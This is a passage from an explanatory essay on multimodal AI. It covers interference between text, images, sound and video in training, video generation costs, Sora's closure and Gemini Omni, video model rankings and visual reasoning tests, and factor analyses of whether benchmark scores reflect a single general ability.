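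Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, dropped the averaging. They trained 268 mixture-of-experts models on text, images and sound, all as tokens, and estimated how much each medium affects each of the others. In their law, a medium's *D* tokens are worth only

*D* · exp(Σ *v* · *h*),

where *h* is another medium's share of all tokens and *v* is the strength of its effect, negative if it does harm. For images acting on text, *v* is −0.558. If a developer adds 100 billion image tokens to a trillion text tokens, *h* is 0.091 and the text is worth about 95% of what it was. A second part of the law covers competition for parameters, and leaves text with the equivalent of 96% of the network. Text loss falls slowly with both quantities, so the reducible part of it would rise by less than 2%.

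That is a small penalty, but it is much larger for a medium that makes up few of the tokens. If text makes up a tenth of the tokens, it has the equivalent of 66% of the parameters, while images at the same share have 47% and sound has 19%. These figures depend on the encoders that Khandelwal and colleagues chose. They tested the law on models of up to 12.6 billion parameters, far below frontier size, and eight of nine predictions came within 2.6% of the measured loss. The exception was text, in a model trained first on text alone and then mostly on images and sound.

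Experiments with diffusion have found less interference. *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared a model trained on 520 billion tokens of text with models trained on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of other media. Adding video without captions slightly improved prediction of ordinary web text. Adding captioned images made it worse, which Tong and colleagues attribute to the captions, because they read very differently from normal prose. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) fits this explanation. It reports that earlier training on text carried over well to pages that mix words and pictures but hardly at all to image captions.

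After 10²¹ operations of training, Tong and colleagues' mixed model had a perplexity of 13.3 on web text, slightly better than a text-only model's 13.6, and it drew slightly better than an image-only one. In mixture-of-experts versions, the mixed model was slightly worse on text, at 12.3 against 12.0. Model design probably explains part of the contrast with Khandelwal and colleagues' results, because Zhou and colleagues had also found that image tokens harmed text performance more than diffusion did, but the data differed as well.

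### What the network should share

The Meta-led study *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) examined where in the network the interference arises. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which lets tokens draw on one another, and a feed-forward block, the part that a mixture of experts divides up. The researchers trained small models on 50 billion text tokens and 50 billion image tokens. When text and images shared every part of the network, text perplexity was 0.27 worse than in a text-only model. When each medium had its own feed-forward block but attention was still shared, text perplexity was 0.21 better than in the text-only model. Separating the attention as well reduced the gain to 0.045, and separating every part eliminated it.

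The gain came with artificially easy pictures, each a single plain colour. With real photographs, even the model with separate blocks was 0.075 worse at text than the text-only model. The comparison still shows that the media benefit from sharing attention but interfere with each other in shared feed-forward blocks, so the better general network has specialised parts.

The same study also kept the total at a trillion tokens and varied the mixture. Lower perplexity is better, and the other columns are test scores.

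| Text / reading images / drawing images | Text perplexity | Understanding images | Following a drawing prompt (GenEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 45% / 45% | 19.27 | 32.7 | 0.148 |
| 50% / 25% / 25% | 15.98 | 37.0 | 0.219 |
| 70% / 25% / 5% | 15.68 | 38.5 | 0.237 |
| 90% / 5% / 5% | 15.48 | 35.8 | 0.204 |

When the total number of training tokens is fixed, giving fewer to text harms the model's text performance, though not by much until text falls well below half. More surprisingly, the best mixture for pictures was 70% text, with only 5% of the tokens used for generating images. The differences between neighbouring mixtures could be chance, since the researchers used one random starting point throughout. But in a larger test, with 13.5 billion parameters and two trillion tokens, the 70% mixture also did better than an even split between text and images on text accuracy (54.3% against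 52.9%) and image understanding (43.1% against 41.4%). It did slightly worse on diffusion loss and on FID (5.23 against 5.13, where lower is better).

The timing of image training also mattered. Models that saw images only after 60% of their training did worse at both text and images than models that saw them from the start, even though both saw the same number of image tokens. The late starters paid less attention to the picture and relied more on what they had learned from text. This is evidence against the shortcut of adding vision to a finished language model.

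### Whether drawing improves understanding

Drawing a bicycle requires some knowledge of bicycles, so the ability to draw might improve a model's answers about pictures. Wen and colleagues tested this with 3,000 questions about images, from charts and geometry to mazes and optical illusions. They compared models that can both interpret and generate images with models that can only interpret them, usually the models from which the first group was built.

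Of the 17 models that answered without drawing anything first, 13 scored lower than their reading-only counterparts. The median change was a loss of 2.5 percentage points, with results ranging from a loss of 7.8 to a gain of 4.0. Wen and colleagues attribute the losses to interference between the two kinds of training. However, the comparison does not isolate that cause, because some of the models had no reading-only version and the researchers substituted the nearest available one, which may have had different training. Two unrelated models, JavisGPT and TokenFlow-XL, also have identical scores in all seven categories, which looks like a copying error.

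Wen and colleagues also report gains on spatial tasks and illusions. Show-o2, for instance, gained 5.0 points on a selection of five such tasks, but only 0.4 over the whole spatial category. The evidence is stronger for letting a model draw intermediate steps while solving a problem. Bagel solved 2% of mazes when it answered directly and 28% when it drew the steps first, and its score on sliding puzzles rose from 1% to 20%. But a bad drawing can mislead a model. Ovis-U1's score on the sliding puzzles fell from 33% to 1% when it drew the steps first.

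*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* has the cleaner experiment, because it changes only the training data. The researchers gave models 50 billion tokens of practice in understanding images, then added between zero and 200 billion tokens of practice in drawing them. Performance on image understanding and text varied slightly, with no trend. But practice in understanding images markedly improved drawing, and so did more text.

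The researchers then trained models on computer-made scenes of simple objects, leaving single concepts out of part of the training. A model that had drawn yellow objects but had never answered a question about one could not answer questions about yellow. Once it was trained on such questions, it learned faster than a model that had never seen the colour. Across the colours and shapes tested, models that had drawn the concept were on average 13 to 27 points more accurate during this further training. So drawing gives a model knowledge that it can't put into words without further training. *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* cites related work that calls this modal aphasia, meaning that a model can reproduce an image accurately but can't reliably recall it in words.

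Some researchers try to bring that knowledge out. *Generation Enhances Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models via Multi-Representation Generation* (2026) describes extra training in which a model redraws its input picture and also draws two maps, one of how far away everything is and one of the separate objects. The researchers report that this improves the model's understanding. Their result is consistent with the Meta-led study, because these drawing tasks are chosen to teach depth and outline, whereas ordinary practice in drawing from captions teaches little that helps a model answer questions. On present evidence, a company that wants a better image generator has good reason to build it on a general model, but adding an image generator is a poor way to make a general model cleverer.

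### Speech

Most early voice assistants built on language models used a chain of three models. One transcribed the user's speech, a language model wrote a reply, and a third model read it aloud. The developer can choose the best model for each step and check the transcript as a written record. But a transcript leaves out tone, hesitation and background noise, so the language model cannot tell a joke from a complaint if the words are the same. The delays of the three models also add up. OpenAI put the average delay of ChatGPT's chain at 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. In May 2024 it introduced GPT-4o, a single network trained on text, images and sound, and reported an average delay of 0.32 seconds. These are OpenAI's own figures and don't measure the quality of the answers, and some of the gain may come from a faster language model.

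Speech takes few enough tokens to fit easily into a language model. At 40 to 50 tokens a second, ten seconds of speech takes 400 to 500 tokens, no more than a written answer of a few paragraphs. The 25 or so words spoken in that time would take perhaps 35 tokens as text, less than a tenth as many.

The mixing experiments suggest that speech also does little harm to the rest of the model, since Khandelwal and colleagues found that sound had almost no effect on text or images. Performance on sound did get worse, mostly because of images, and a larger network helped more than extra recordings. That gives large general models an advantage in speech, because they have spare parameters. Aghajanyan and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter model also supports this. It predicted speech and text better, on average, than two separate models of the same size. Neither experiment involved a conversation, so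 the case against chaining separate models still depends more on delay and lost tone than on measured quality.

### The size of a video

Video is a different matter. Take a ten-second clip at 24 frames a second, in the 720p format, which is 1,280 by 720 pixels. Suppose an encoder compresses it 4 times in time and 16 times in each direction:

- 10 × 24 = 240 frames, which become 60 after compression.
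- Each compressed frame has 1,280 / 16 = 80 positions across and 720 / 16 = 45 down, or 3,600 tokens.
- 60 × 3,600 = 216,000 tokens.

A text answer of 500 tokens is 432 times shorter, and the network can write it by processing each new token once. With diffusion, the network processes all 216,000 tokens at every step. Over the 25 steps that Tong and colleagues used for images, that is 5.4 million tokens, 10,800 times as many as for the text answer. A common technique for making the result follow the prompt more closely runs the network twice at each step, which doubles the total.

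Predicting the video token by token would avoid the repeated steps of diffusion, but the model would have to produce the tokens in order, which would take 36 minutes for this clip at 100 tokens a second. Diffusion can work on all the tokens at once, so a company can shorten the wait by using more processors. Attention adds to the computation, because if every token can draw on every other, each layer must process about 47 billion pairs at each step. Developers can reduce the computation with stronger compression, fewer steps or attention limited to nearby tokens, usually at some risk to quality.

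A model needs far less computation to interpret a video than to generate one. Tong and colleagues gave their models one low-resolution frame per second, at about 256 tokens a frame, so the models processed ten seconds of video as about 2,560 tokens in a single pass. This helps explain why general models could answer questions about video before they could produce it.

Training has a similar imbalance. Tong and colleagues estimated that as a network grows, the ideal amount of training data rises faster for images than for text. The ideal ratio of image data to text data is 51 times as high for a model with a trillion parameters as for one with a billion. Their mixture-of-experts figures give a smaller increase, of about ten times, but that still makes it awkward to train a model well on both media in one run.

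These calculations give the strongest technical argument for a separate video model. A frontier language model needs a very large network because handling text well takes knowledge and reasoning. Sending 5.4 million video tokens through that network would use its full computation on every token, even those that show a patch of sky. A smaller video network that needed a tenth of the computation per token would still use about a thousand times as much in total as the text answer, but only a tenth as much as the large network would use on the same video. A general model can get much of the same saving by sending image and video tokens through separate, smaller blocks, while its attention still connects them to the text.

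## Video generation from Sora to Gemini Omni

The cost of producing so many tokens has led one frontier company, OpenAI, to stop selling video. On 24 March 2026, it announced that it would close Sora, its video generator. Two months later, Google introduced Gemini Omni as a first step towards a model that can create in any medium. Critics of general models can cite Sora's closure as evidence, while supporters can cite Gemini Omni's launch.

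### The closure of Sora

OpenAI previewed Sora in February 2024. In September 2025 it released a second version with an iPhone app for making and sharing short clips, and suggested that this might be video's equivalent of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. According to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*, the app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT, but by January downloads had fallen 45%. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* puts Sora's losses at roughly $1 million a day. Its daily users peaked at around a million and soon fell to less than half that.

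OpenAI said it wanted to narrow its focus and free staff and computing power. A week earlier Fidji Simo, who ran its applications, had told employees to pause "side quests" and concentrate on coding and business users, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality*. OpenAI had also reportedly moved Sora's processors to a new model for coding and business products, code-named Spud. Sora had also drawn complaints. Users made clips of Michael Jackson and Martin Luther King Jr., and OpenAI restricted videos of public figures only after family estates and an actors' union protested, according to AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026).

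The closure ended a deal with Disney, which had agreed to license more than 200 characters to OpenAI and invest $1 billion in the company. No money had changed hands. OpenAI also decided against offering video in ChatGPT. The Sora team had proposed training a new model for that purpose, but the company considered it too expensive.

All this is good evidence about money but much weaker evidence about technology. Each clip took minutes to generate, the audience was shrinking, and OpenAI could use the same processors to serve programmers and businesses who paid more. Sora 2 Pro ranked only 19th on one public leaderboard by then, so OpenAI would have had to spend heavily just to catch up. But nobody reported that the proposed ChatGPT video model would not have worked, and other companies went on releasing video generators.

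The closure suggests that a company can drop video generation without obvious harm to its general model. Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with an adapted setup. This fits the experiments in which training a model to draw did little for its understanding of images, though nobody can know how Astra would have done if OpenAI had not dropped video.

OpenAI continued some of its work on video. It kept the Sora research team and assigned it to world simulation to improve robots. World simulation means predicting how a physical scene will change.

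### What Google has disclosed about Gemini Omni

Google launched Omni on 19 May 2026 and described it in *Introducing Gemini Omni* as a model that can "create anything from any input — starting with video". Omni's inputs are very general, covering text, images, sound and video, but its first version, Omni Flash, created only video with a soundtrack. Google promised image and audio output later.

The updates since then have mostly made it a better video tool. Google's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control*, from August, describes these changes:

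- A user can extend a clip in steps of 10 seconds, up to 40 seconds in total. The model looks at up to 10 seconds of earlier footage when it does this, while previous models looked only at the last second.
- A user can supply the first and last frames and have the model fill in the movement between them.
- Drafts in a lower resolution, 360p, cost a third as much as standard 720p clips, and finished clips can be enlarged to 4K.

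In November, Omni 1.2 Flash raised the length of a single clip from 10 seconds to 15. *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Oberoi, 2026) also describes smoother speech and better editing of a clip over several rounds of conversation. Google cut the price by 30%, according to *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026).

Google has not said whether Omni shares a network with the main Gemini model, which is the important question for the dispute over general models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026), the official description of the model, states that it is a transformer and that it "combines Gemini's intelligence with our generative media models". At least three designs fit that description. Omni could be one network trained on everything. It could be a copy of Gemini that Google trained further for video, which would make it a specialised model descended from a general one. Or it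 could be a Gemini model connected to a separate generator derived from Veo, Google's earlier video model. The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash, a conversational video-generation model* (2026) noted at the launch that Google had not explained how Omni's design related to Veo's.

Google seems to maintain Omni as a separate model from the main Gemini family, with an unknown amount of Gemini inside it. Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash Preview* describes video output alongside text replies "in a single model", so Omni looks like a version of Gemini that can also generate video, but a product that Google calls a single model can still contain several networks. The same documentation limits a request to 131,072 tokens, whereas Gemini 3.8 Flash, from the main family, accepts up to a million. Gemini 3.8 Flash also takes in video but replies only in text. Google DeepMind's *Gemini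 3.8 Flash* (2026) names Gemini 3.7 Flash as the model on which Google based it, while the description of Omni names no base model.

Google also presents Omni mainly as a video tool. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Omni*, advertises strong results for four uses: editing video and generating it from text, a picture or other reference material.

### Who makes the best video models

Public rankings of video models rely mostly on blind votes. A user sees two clips made from the same prompt, without knowing which model made which, and picks the better one. Software turns the votes into ratings like those in chess. If one model's rating is *d* points above another's, it should win a share

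1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

of their contests. A lead of 36 points corresponds to about 55% of the votes, and a lead of 173 points to about 73%.

By 1 December 2026, Arena (2026) had collected 983,988 votes on 51 text-to-video models. The table shows the highest-ranked model from each company in Arena's top 15, along with Google's older Veo.

| Rank | Model | Company | Also makes a leading language model? | Rating | Median cost per video |
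|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | Google | yes | 1,541 | $0.70 |
| 4 | Kling 4.0 | Kuaishou | no | 1,505 | $1.54 |
| 5 | Grok Imagine Video 1.5 | xAI | yes | 1,487 | $0.96 |
| 6 | Seedance 2.5 | ByteDance | yes | 1,487 | $2.31 |
| 8 | Wan 3.0 | Alibaba | yes | 1,476 | $2.00 |
| 9 | Muse Video | Meta | yes | 1,458 | not given |
| 10 | SkyReels V4 | SkyReels | no | 1,458 | $1.20 |
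| 11 | MiniMax H3 | MiniMax | yes | 1,456 | $0.80 |
| 12 | FLUX 3 Video | Black Forest Labs | no | 1,456 | $0.85 |
| 14 | Sora 2 Pro | OpenAI | yes | 1,368 | $0.80 |
| 15 | Veo 3.1 | Google | yes | 1,364 | $3.20 |

Most of the leading video models therefore come from companies that also make strong general language models, although several of those companies, such as MiniMax and Alibaba, are some way behind the frontier in language. Such companies have the processors, engineers and money to train video models. The main exception is Kling, whose maker, Kuaishou, runs a short-video app. Voters would be expected to prefer Kling 4.0 to Omni about 45% of the time. Of the three companies with the strongest public language models (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), only Google still has a competitive video model.

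Omni's first place is recent. In the spring, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 led Arena with 1,460 points, just ahead of Alibaba's HappyHorse 1.0 with 1,444, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*. In June the two were level at the top of Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, more than 100 points ahead of Kling 3.0 and Veo 3.1. Omni then took the lead on Arena. By August it also led in animating still pictures, with 1,365 points for clips without sound on Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, against 1,346 for MiniMax H3 and 1,337 for Seedance 2.0.

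This is mild evidence against the claim that video generation is developing separately from general models. The model most closely tied to a general one leads, and it costs less than half as much per video as Kling 4.0. But Google may be accepting a loss to win customers, so the price may not reflect its costs, and Omni is newer than most of its rivals. Blind votes also reward clips that look good and follow the prompt, which can still get the physics wrong.

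The leading general models do not appear to generate footage themselves. OpenAI said in March that ChatGPT would not support video, and none of Arena's top 15 is a GPT or Claude model. Omni and Veo are on the list, but Gemini 4 is not there under its own name. To get a filmed scene from GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, a user has to connect the model to a separate generator. These models can also write a program that draws an animation frame by frame, which works surprisingly well on some tasks.

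### Video models as general models of vision

Some researchers expect video models to become general in a different sense, by doing every task that involves images. They draw an analogy with GPT-3, which handled many language tasks without separate training for each. Computer vision still relies on separate programs for outlining objects, finding edges or sharpening blurred photographs. A model that has learned to continue any video might be able to do all of these on request.

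Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), all at Google DeepMind, tested this with the company's Veo 3 model in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*. They gave the model a picture as the first frame and an instruction, and it produced an eight-second video. To find edges, for example, they asked for the outlines to turn black and everything else to fade away. They tried 62 tasks 12 times each and judged the results themselves, then measured seven tasks more carefully. They analysed 18,384 videos in total.

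Veo 3 could do a wide range of tasks without being trained specifically for them, including colouring old photographs, showing how to roll a burrito and moving a circle through a maze. On the tasks that were measured, it usually did worse than specialised programs. Its edge detection scored 0.77, against 0.90 for the best dedicated system. It scored 0.74 at outlining objects, about the same as Google's image model Nano Banana but below the specialised program SAM 2. On puzzles that required rotating or reflecting an object, it did worse than random guessing.

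Several of these scores are generous, because they count the best of ten attempts. Veo 3 solved 78% of small mazes this way, compared with 14% for Veo 2. If every maze were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a success rate of *p* on a single attempt would give

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.78,

so *p* would be only about 14%. The true figure is probably higher, because some mazes are easier than others, but a user who asks once should expect far less than 78%. The wording also mattered a great deal. On one symmetry task, the best and worst prompts differed by 64 percentage points.

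Wiedemer and colleagues tested Veo through a Google service in which a language model first rewrites each prompt, and they think this language model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve the mazes, symmetry puzzles or a navigation task from the picture alone, so Veo itself seems to have contributed to the results on those tasks.

"Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners" argues that Veo 3 resembles GPT-3 in 2020, which also did worse than specialised models on many tasks before general models overtook them. The paper predicts that video models will replace most specialised vision programs once they are cheap and reliable enough. General models would then have prevailed within vision, but it would still be unclear whether the same network should also write text. AlphaFold 3, for example, handles many kinds of molecules but does nothing else.

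### Later tests of visual reasoning

The newer video models remain unreliable. *VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) has 27 kinds of task, such as solving a maze, untying a knot or moving objects in a set order. It uses realistic pictures to make the test fairer, because video models did worse on abstract line drawings, which look unlike their training footage.

Their score multiplies how far the video gets towards the goal by its average mark on a checklist of rules. A rule that the video breaks *x* times earns 1/(*x* + 1), so a video that breaks one of four rules twice and keeps the others averages (1 + 1 + 1 + 1/3)/4, or about 0.83. Because the two numbers are multiplied, a video in which nothing moves cannot score well merely by breaking no rules.

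Seedance 2.0 came first with 51.0%, followed by MiniMax H3 with 44.4% and Kling 3.0 with 44.0%. Sora 2 scored 36.7% and Veo 3.1 32.0%. The models let objects collapse or change, broke the rules of puzzles and lost track of tasks with several steps. Scores usually fell as tasks got harder. Seedance's fell from 64.4% on easy tasks with physical objects to 44.4% on hard ones.

He and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one leading model had solved in a trial and at least one had failed, so 51% does not measure how much visual reasoning video models have mastered. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, did the judging. The ranking and the kinds of failure are more informative than the exact percentages.

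They also found that the later steps of diffusion mostly refined what the early steps had established. A video model that starts with the wrong path through a maze will probably draw that path in more detail, but a language model that reasons at length can write down a mistake, detect it and try again.

One attraction of the approach is that people can follow a model's reasoning frame by frame, but the frames can be misleading. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) cites a test in which models' final answers improved while the intermediate frames remained inconsistent or invented.

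### Writing a program instead of generating a video

*Solve Vision with Code* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct comparison between general models and video models. It used a test of 500 visual problems built for video models, in which the model gets a first frame and an instruction and has to produce a video of the solution. The researchers gave each problem to a general language model working as a programming assistant. It had one attempt and 30 minutes to write a program that drew the frames, without calling an image or video generator. The test's own software then scored the video.

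| System | Kind | Score (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | general, writing a program | 0.923 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | general, writing a program | 0.894 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | general, writing a program | 0.893 |
| Wan 2.2, trained on this kind of problem | video | 0.670 |
| GLM-5 | general, writing a program | 0.572 |
| Seedance 2.0 | video | 0.499 |
| Kling 3.0 | video | 0.392 |
| Veo 3.1 | video | 0.309 |
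| Wan 2.2, original | video | 0.182 |

Google's language model scored nearly three times as high as its video model. In one problem, a row of circles grew from left to right, and the model had to choose the next one from four options. Claude's program measured the circles at 21, 39 and 57 pixels wide, calculated that each was 18 pixels wider than the last, and looked for one 75 pixels wide. GPT-6 Astra found the answer before writing its program, which only highlighted the right option. Both general models did the reasoning themselves and used the video only to present the result.

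The problems suited programs because software had drawn them in flat colours and exact shapes, which another program could easily take apart. Luo and colleagues doubt that this would work as well with real footage, where objects overlap and the light changes. The programming assistants also had tools and time to check their work, while each video model produced one clip. The gap was narrowest on problems about transforming objects, where the specially trained Wan 2.2 scored 0.840 and the best assistant 0.933. Luo and colleagues took the video models' scores from an earlier ranking, which does not list Omni among its leaders. *VGI-Bench* did not test Omni either, so there is still no good evidence on whether Omni's link to Gemini makes it reason better.

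Special training raised Wan 2.2's score from 0.182 to 0.670, but its developers had trained it on the same families of problems as the test and rewarded it using the test's own scoring software. *ViDecide* (2026) suggests that such gains can be narrow. A related version of Wan 2.2, which had scored 0.517 in the ranking, solved only 11.3% of a test that required several steps, and another model from the same project solved 7.7%.

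*ViDecide* got better results by generating frames in order. A standard video diffusion model works on all the frames of a clip together, so it settles the ending at the same time as the beginning. In the experiments, models of this kind did not learn even the basic rules of the puzzles, and most of their failures were illegal moves. When the researchers had the model finish each frame before starting the next, and let it stop when the task was done, it rarely broke the rules. It solved 77.9% of FlowFree puzzles, in which the player joins matching dots with lines that may not cross. Video models, like language models, therefore seem to reason better when they work in order, but they don't need to share a network with a language model to do so.

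### From making clips to simulating the world

Working in order is also essential for the world simulation that OpenAI assigned to its Sora team. A video generator estimates which frames could plausibly follow from a picture and a prompt. A simulator for robots has to estimate

*p*(next state | current state, action),

the probability of each possible outcome if the robot does one particular thing. The robot chooses its next action after seeing the result of the last one, so the simulator cannot generate the whole clip at once.

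A video model used to train robots also has to meet a harder standard. A clip of a cup being knocked over only has to look convincing. If a robot is practising how to pick up that cup, a fall that looks right but happens at the wrong moment will teach it a bad grip. Votes on which clip looks better do not measure this kind of accuracy. Google DeepMind acknowledges that Omni still has trouble with complex motion, and the best model on *VGI-Bench* got little more than half marks for handling objects.

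A good simulator would be valuable because robots learn slowly and break things in the real world. Google DeepMind expects video generators to speed up robotics by producing artificial training data, and some robot controllers are already built on video models. The buyers would be robotics companies rather than people sharing clips on their phones. A general model could use the simulator as it already uses a protein-folding program, by trying out an action and reading the result. In that case, video prediction would stay in a specialised model, even if the general model decided what to simulate.

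## What benchmark scores show about a single general ability

OpenAI could close its video generator without obvious harm to its language models because the two were separate systems. The claim that general ability is splitting up is about the general-purpose models themselves. If it is true, one model pulls ahead in programming and another in science, and no single ranking holds across tasks. Researchers test this with tables of benchmark scores. If the models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the others, a single number per model describes the table almost completely. The more the models have specialised, the worse that number fits the scores.

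### Principal component analysis

Psychologists faced the same question about people. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed a single general intelligence to explain it. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, treats AI models as the people and benchmarks as the mental tests. The main tool, principal component analysis, works like this:

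1. Researchers make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. They rescale each column so that its average is 0 and its variance, a measure of spread, is 1. With *K* benchmarks, the total variance is *K*.
3. They find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, keeping the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This is the first component, and its variance divided by *K* is the share of the variance it explains.
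4. They repeat the search for a second component that has no correlation with the first, and so on.

In the simplest case, every pair of benchmarks has the same correlation *r*. A correlation of 1 means that scores on the two benchmarks rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means that one gives no hint of the other. The best weights are then all equal, and the first component explains

(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*

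of the variance. With four benchmarks, this is 92.5% if *r* is 0.90 and 57% if *r* is 0.43. It is still 25% if *r* is 0, because one of four unrelated benchmarks accounts for a quarter of the total by itself. When the correlations are unequal, the formula with their average gives the smallest share that the first component can have.

Factor analysis is similar to principal component analysis, but it leaves out variation peculiar to a single benchmark, such as luck with its questions. Its general factor is the one dimension that best accounts for what the benchmarks have in common. Percentages from the two methods are not strictly comparable, but the methods usually give the same answer on whether one dimension dominates.

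### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, combines many benchmark scores into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which resembles the Rasch model but rates the difficulty of whole benchmarks instead of single questions and gives each benchmark its own slope. Because capability and difficulty share one scale, the index can compare two models that have no benchmarks in common by using other models that took benchmarks from both sets. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

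Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of the data behind the index. The first component explains about half of the variance. Its listed weights are all positive and of similar size, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, down to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath. With many benchmarks, the formula above gives a share of variance close to *r*, so a share of one half corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.5.

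The second component was much smaller and only just larger than random data would produce. It gave positive weights to tests of office work, computer use and a factory-building game, and negative weights to tests of video understanding, visual physics and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. A colleague of the essay's author recognised the pattern at once as Claude, which is why the component is called "Claudiness".

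In a separate analysis, Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank on a programming test nearly as well as its rank on another mathematics test.

### Larger tables from 2026

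Two studies found that a single dimension explained most of the variation in models' benchmark scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed twelve benchmarks, using a July 2026 table with 96 complete rows, each for a model at one reasoning setting. The first component explained 79.4% of the variance.

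Zhu also checked how many components were larger than chance would produce. The first had a variance of 9.53 out of a possible 12, while random tables of the same size reached 1.79 only one time in twenty. The second had 0.91, which is below what random tables often produce. The general factor became more dominant when Zhu kept only one row per model, so the result did not come from counting the same model several times at different reasoning settings.

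A third table is much wider, but only 23% of it is filled. For *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. In the parts of the table without gaps, two factors explained more than 90% of the variation. In tests on hidden scores, the researchers could use five benchmarks to predict the rest of a model's scores with a median error of 3.93 points. The five covered science, expert knowledge, programming contests, general knowledge and the abstract puzzles of the first ARC-AGI test.

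The paper's most useful test of the claim that a single general ability is fading was to predict the scores of 27 new models. Each model's predictions used only data from before its release and five of its own scores, and the median error was 4.83 points. If models were rapidly developing separate specialities, patterns learned from older models should have predicted the newer ones badly. The error is still large enough to reorder the leading models, which often differ by only a point or two. The public scores also come from many sources with different settings, and developers choose which ones to publish.

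### Deep and contingent explanations

Epoch AI's essay describes two possible worlds that would produce nearly the same table of benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that one ability, which improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many unrelated abilities, and each needs its own work. Developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do everything, so the scores still rise together.

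The transfer experiments are relevant to the same choice, because a company loses little by training for a single field only if the world is contingent. The essay's author expects broad improvement to continue in either world, as long as growth and investment continue to pay for it.

A small calculation shows why the table alone cannot settle this. Suppose each score is the sum of a part that all the benchmarks share, with variance *V*, and a part of its own, with variance 1. Any two benchmarks then have a correlation of

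*V* / (*V* + 1),

which is 0.90 if *V* is 9. Nothing in the calculation identifies the shared part, which could be a general ability or something else that varies from model to model.

Scores on different tests can correlate because of the models' release dates, even without any shared ability. Suppose one team works only on mathematics and another only on programming, and each adds 20 points a year. A model from the first year scores 10 on both tests, and a model from the fourth year scores 70 on both. The scores correlate perfectly although neither team helped the other. Epoch AI's data carry this risk because one of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models so far apart will rank the same way on almost any test.

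Two of the studies adjusted scores for the models' release dates. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor. After the adjustment, the factor's share of the variation the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. With only 96 rows, this drop is very uncertain, and the data are compatible with anything from a small rise to a fall of 33 points. Krakauer made a similar adjustment for 19 models on five benchmarks, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. All the correlations stayed positive. Release dates therefore inflate the general factor but do not account for all of it.

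The size of models has a similar effect. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) concluded that the dominant factor in scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models, was largely a stand-in for the number of parameters. Zhu reports that Kearns's correction for size lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. The factor could still reflect a real general ability caused by size, if adding parameters improves a model at everything, as GPT-3's developers found.

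Two models from different companies may also have the same strengths because their developers used similar data and methods. Developers train most language models on overlapping collections of web text, with nearly the same network design, and tune them for many of the same public benchmarks.

In 1916 Godfrey Thomson, a critic of Spearman, made a related point about people. He argued that tests would correlate if each drew on an overlapping sample of many small abilities, even if there were no general ability. If there are 100 equally important, unrelated skills and each test uses 60 of them at random, two tests will typically share 36, which gives a correlation of 36/60, or 0.6. A programming test and a mathematics test may both need arithmetic, careful reading and the ability to keep track of a long argument. A model that improves at those three will do better on both tests. That is a kind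 of transfer, but it depends on which skills the two tasks share.

The essay's author regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic programming and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. The author counts the companies' heavy spending on specialised training environments as stronger evidence, though that spending fits both worlds. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) adds some support. Across 34 models from ten companies, scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of science questions, and SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, correlated at 0.72. But the rate at which one score rose with the other was five times as high for Google's models as for DeepSeek's, and DeepSeek shifted its emphasis from science questions to programming between releases. These rates are very rough, because the paper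 covers an average of only three or four models per company.

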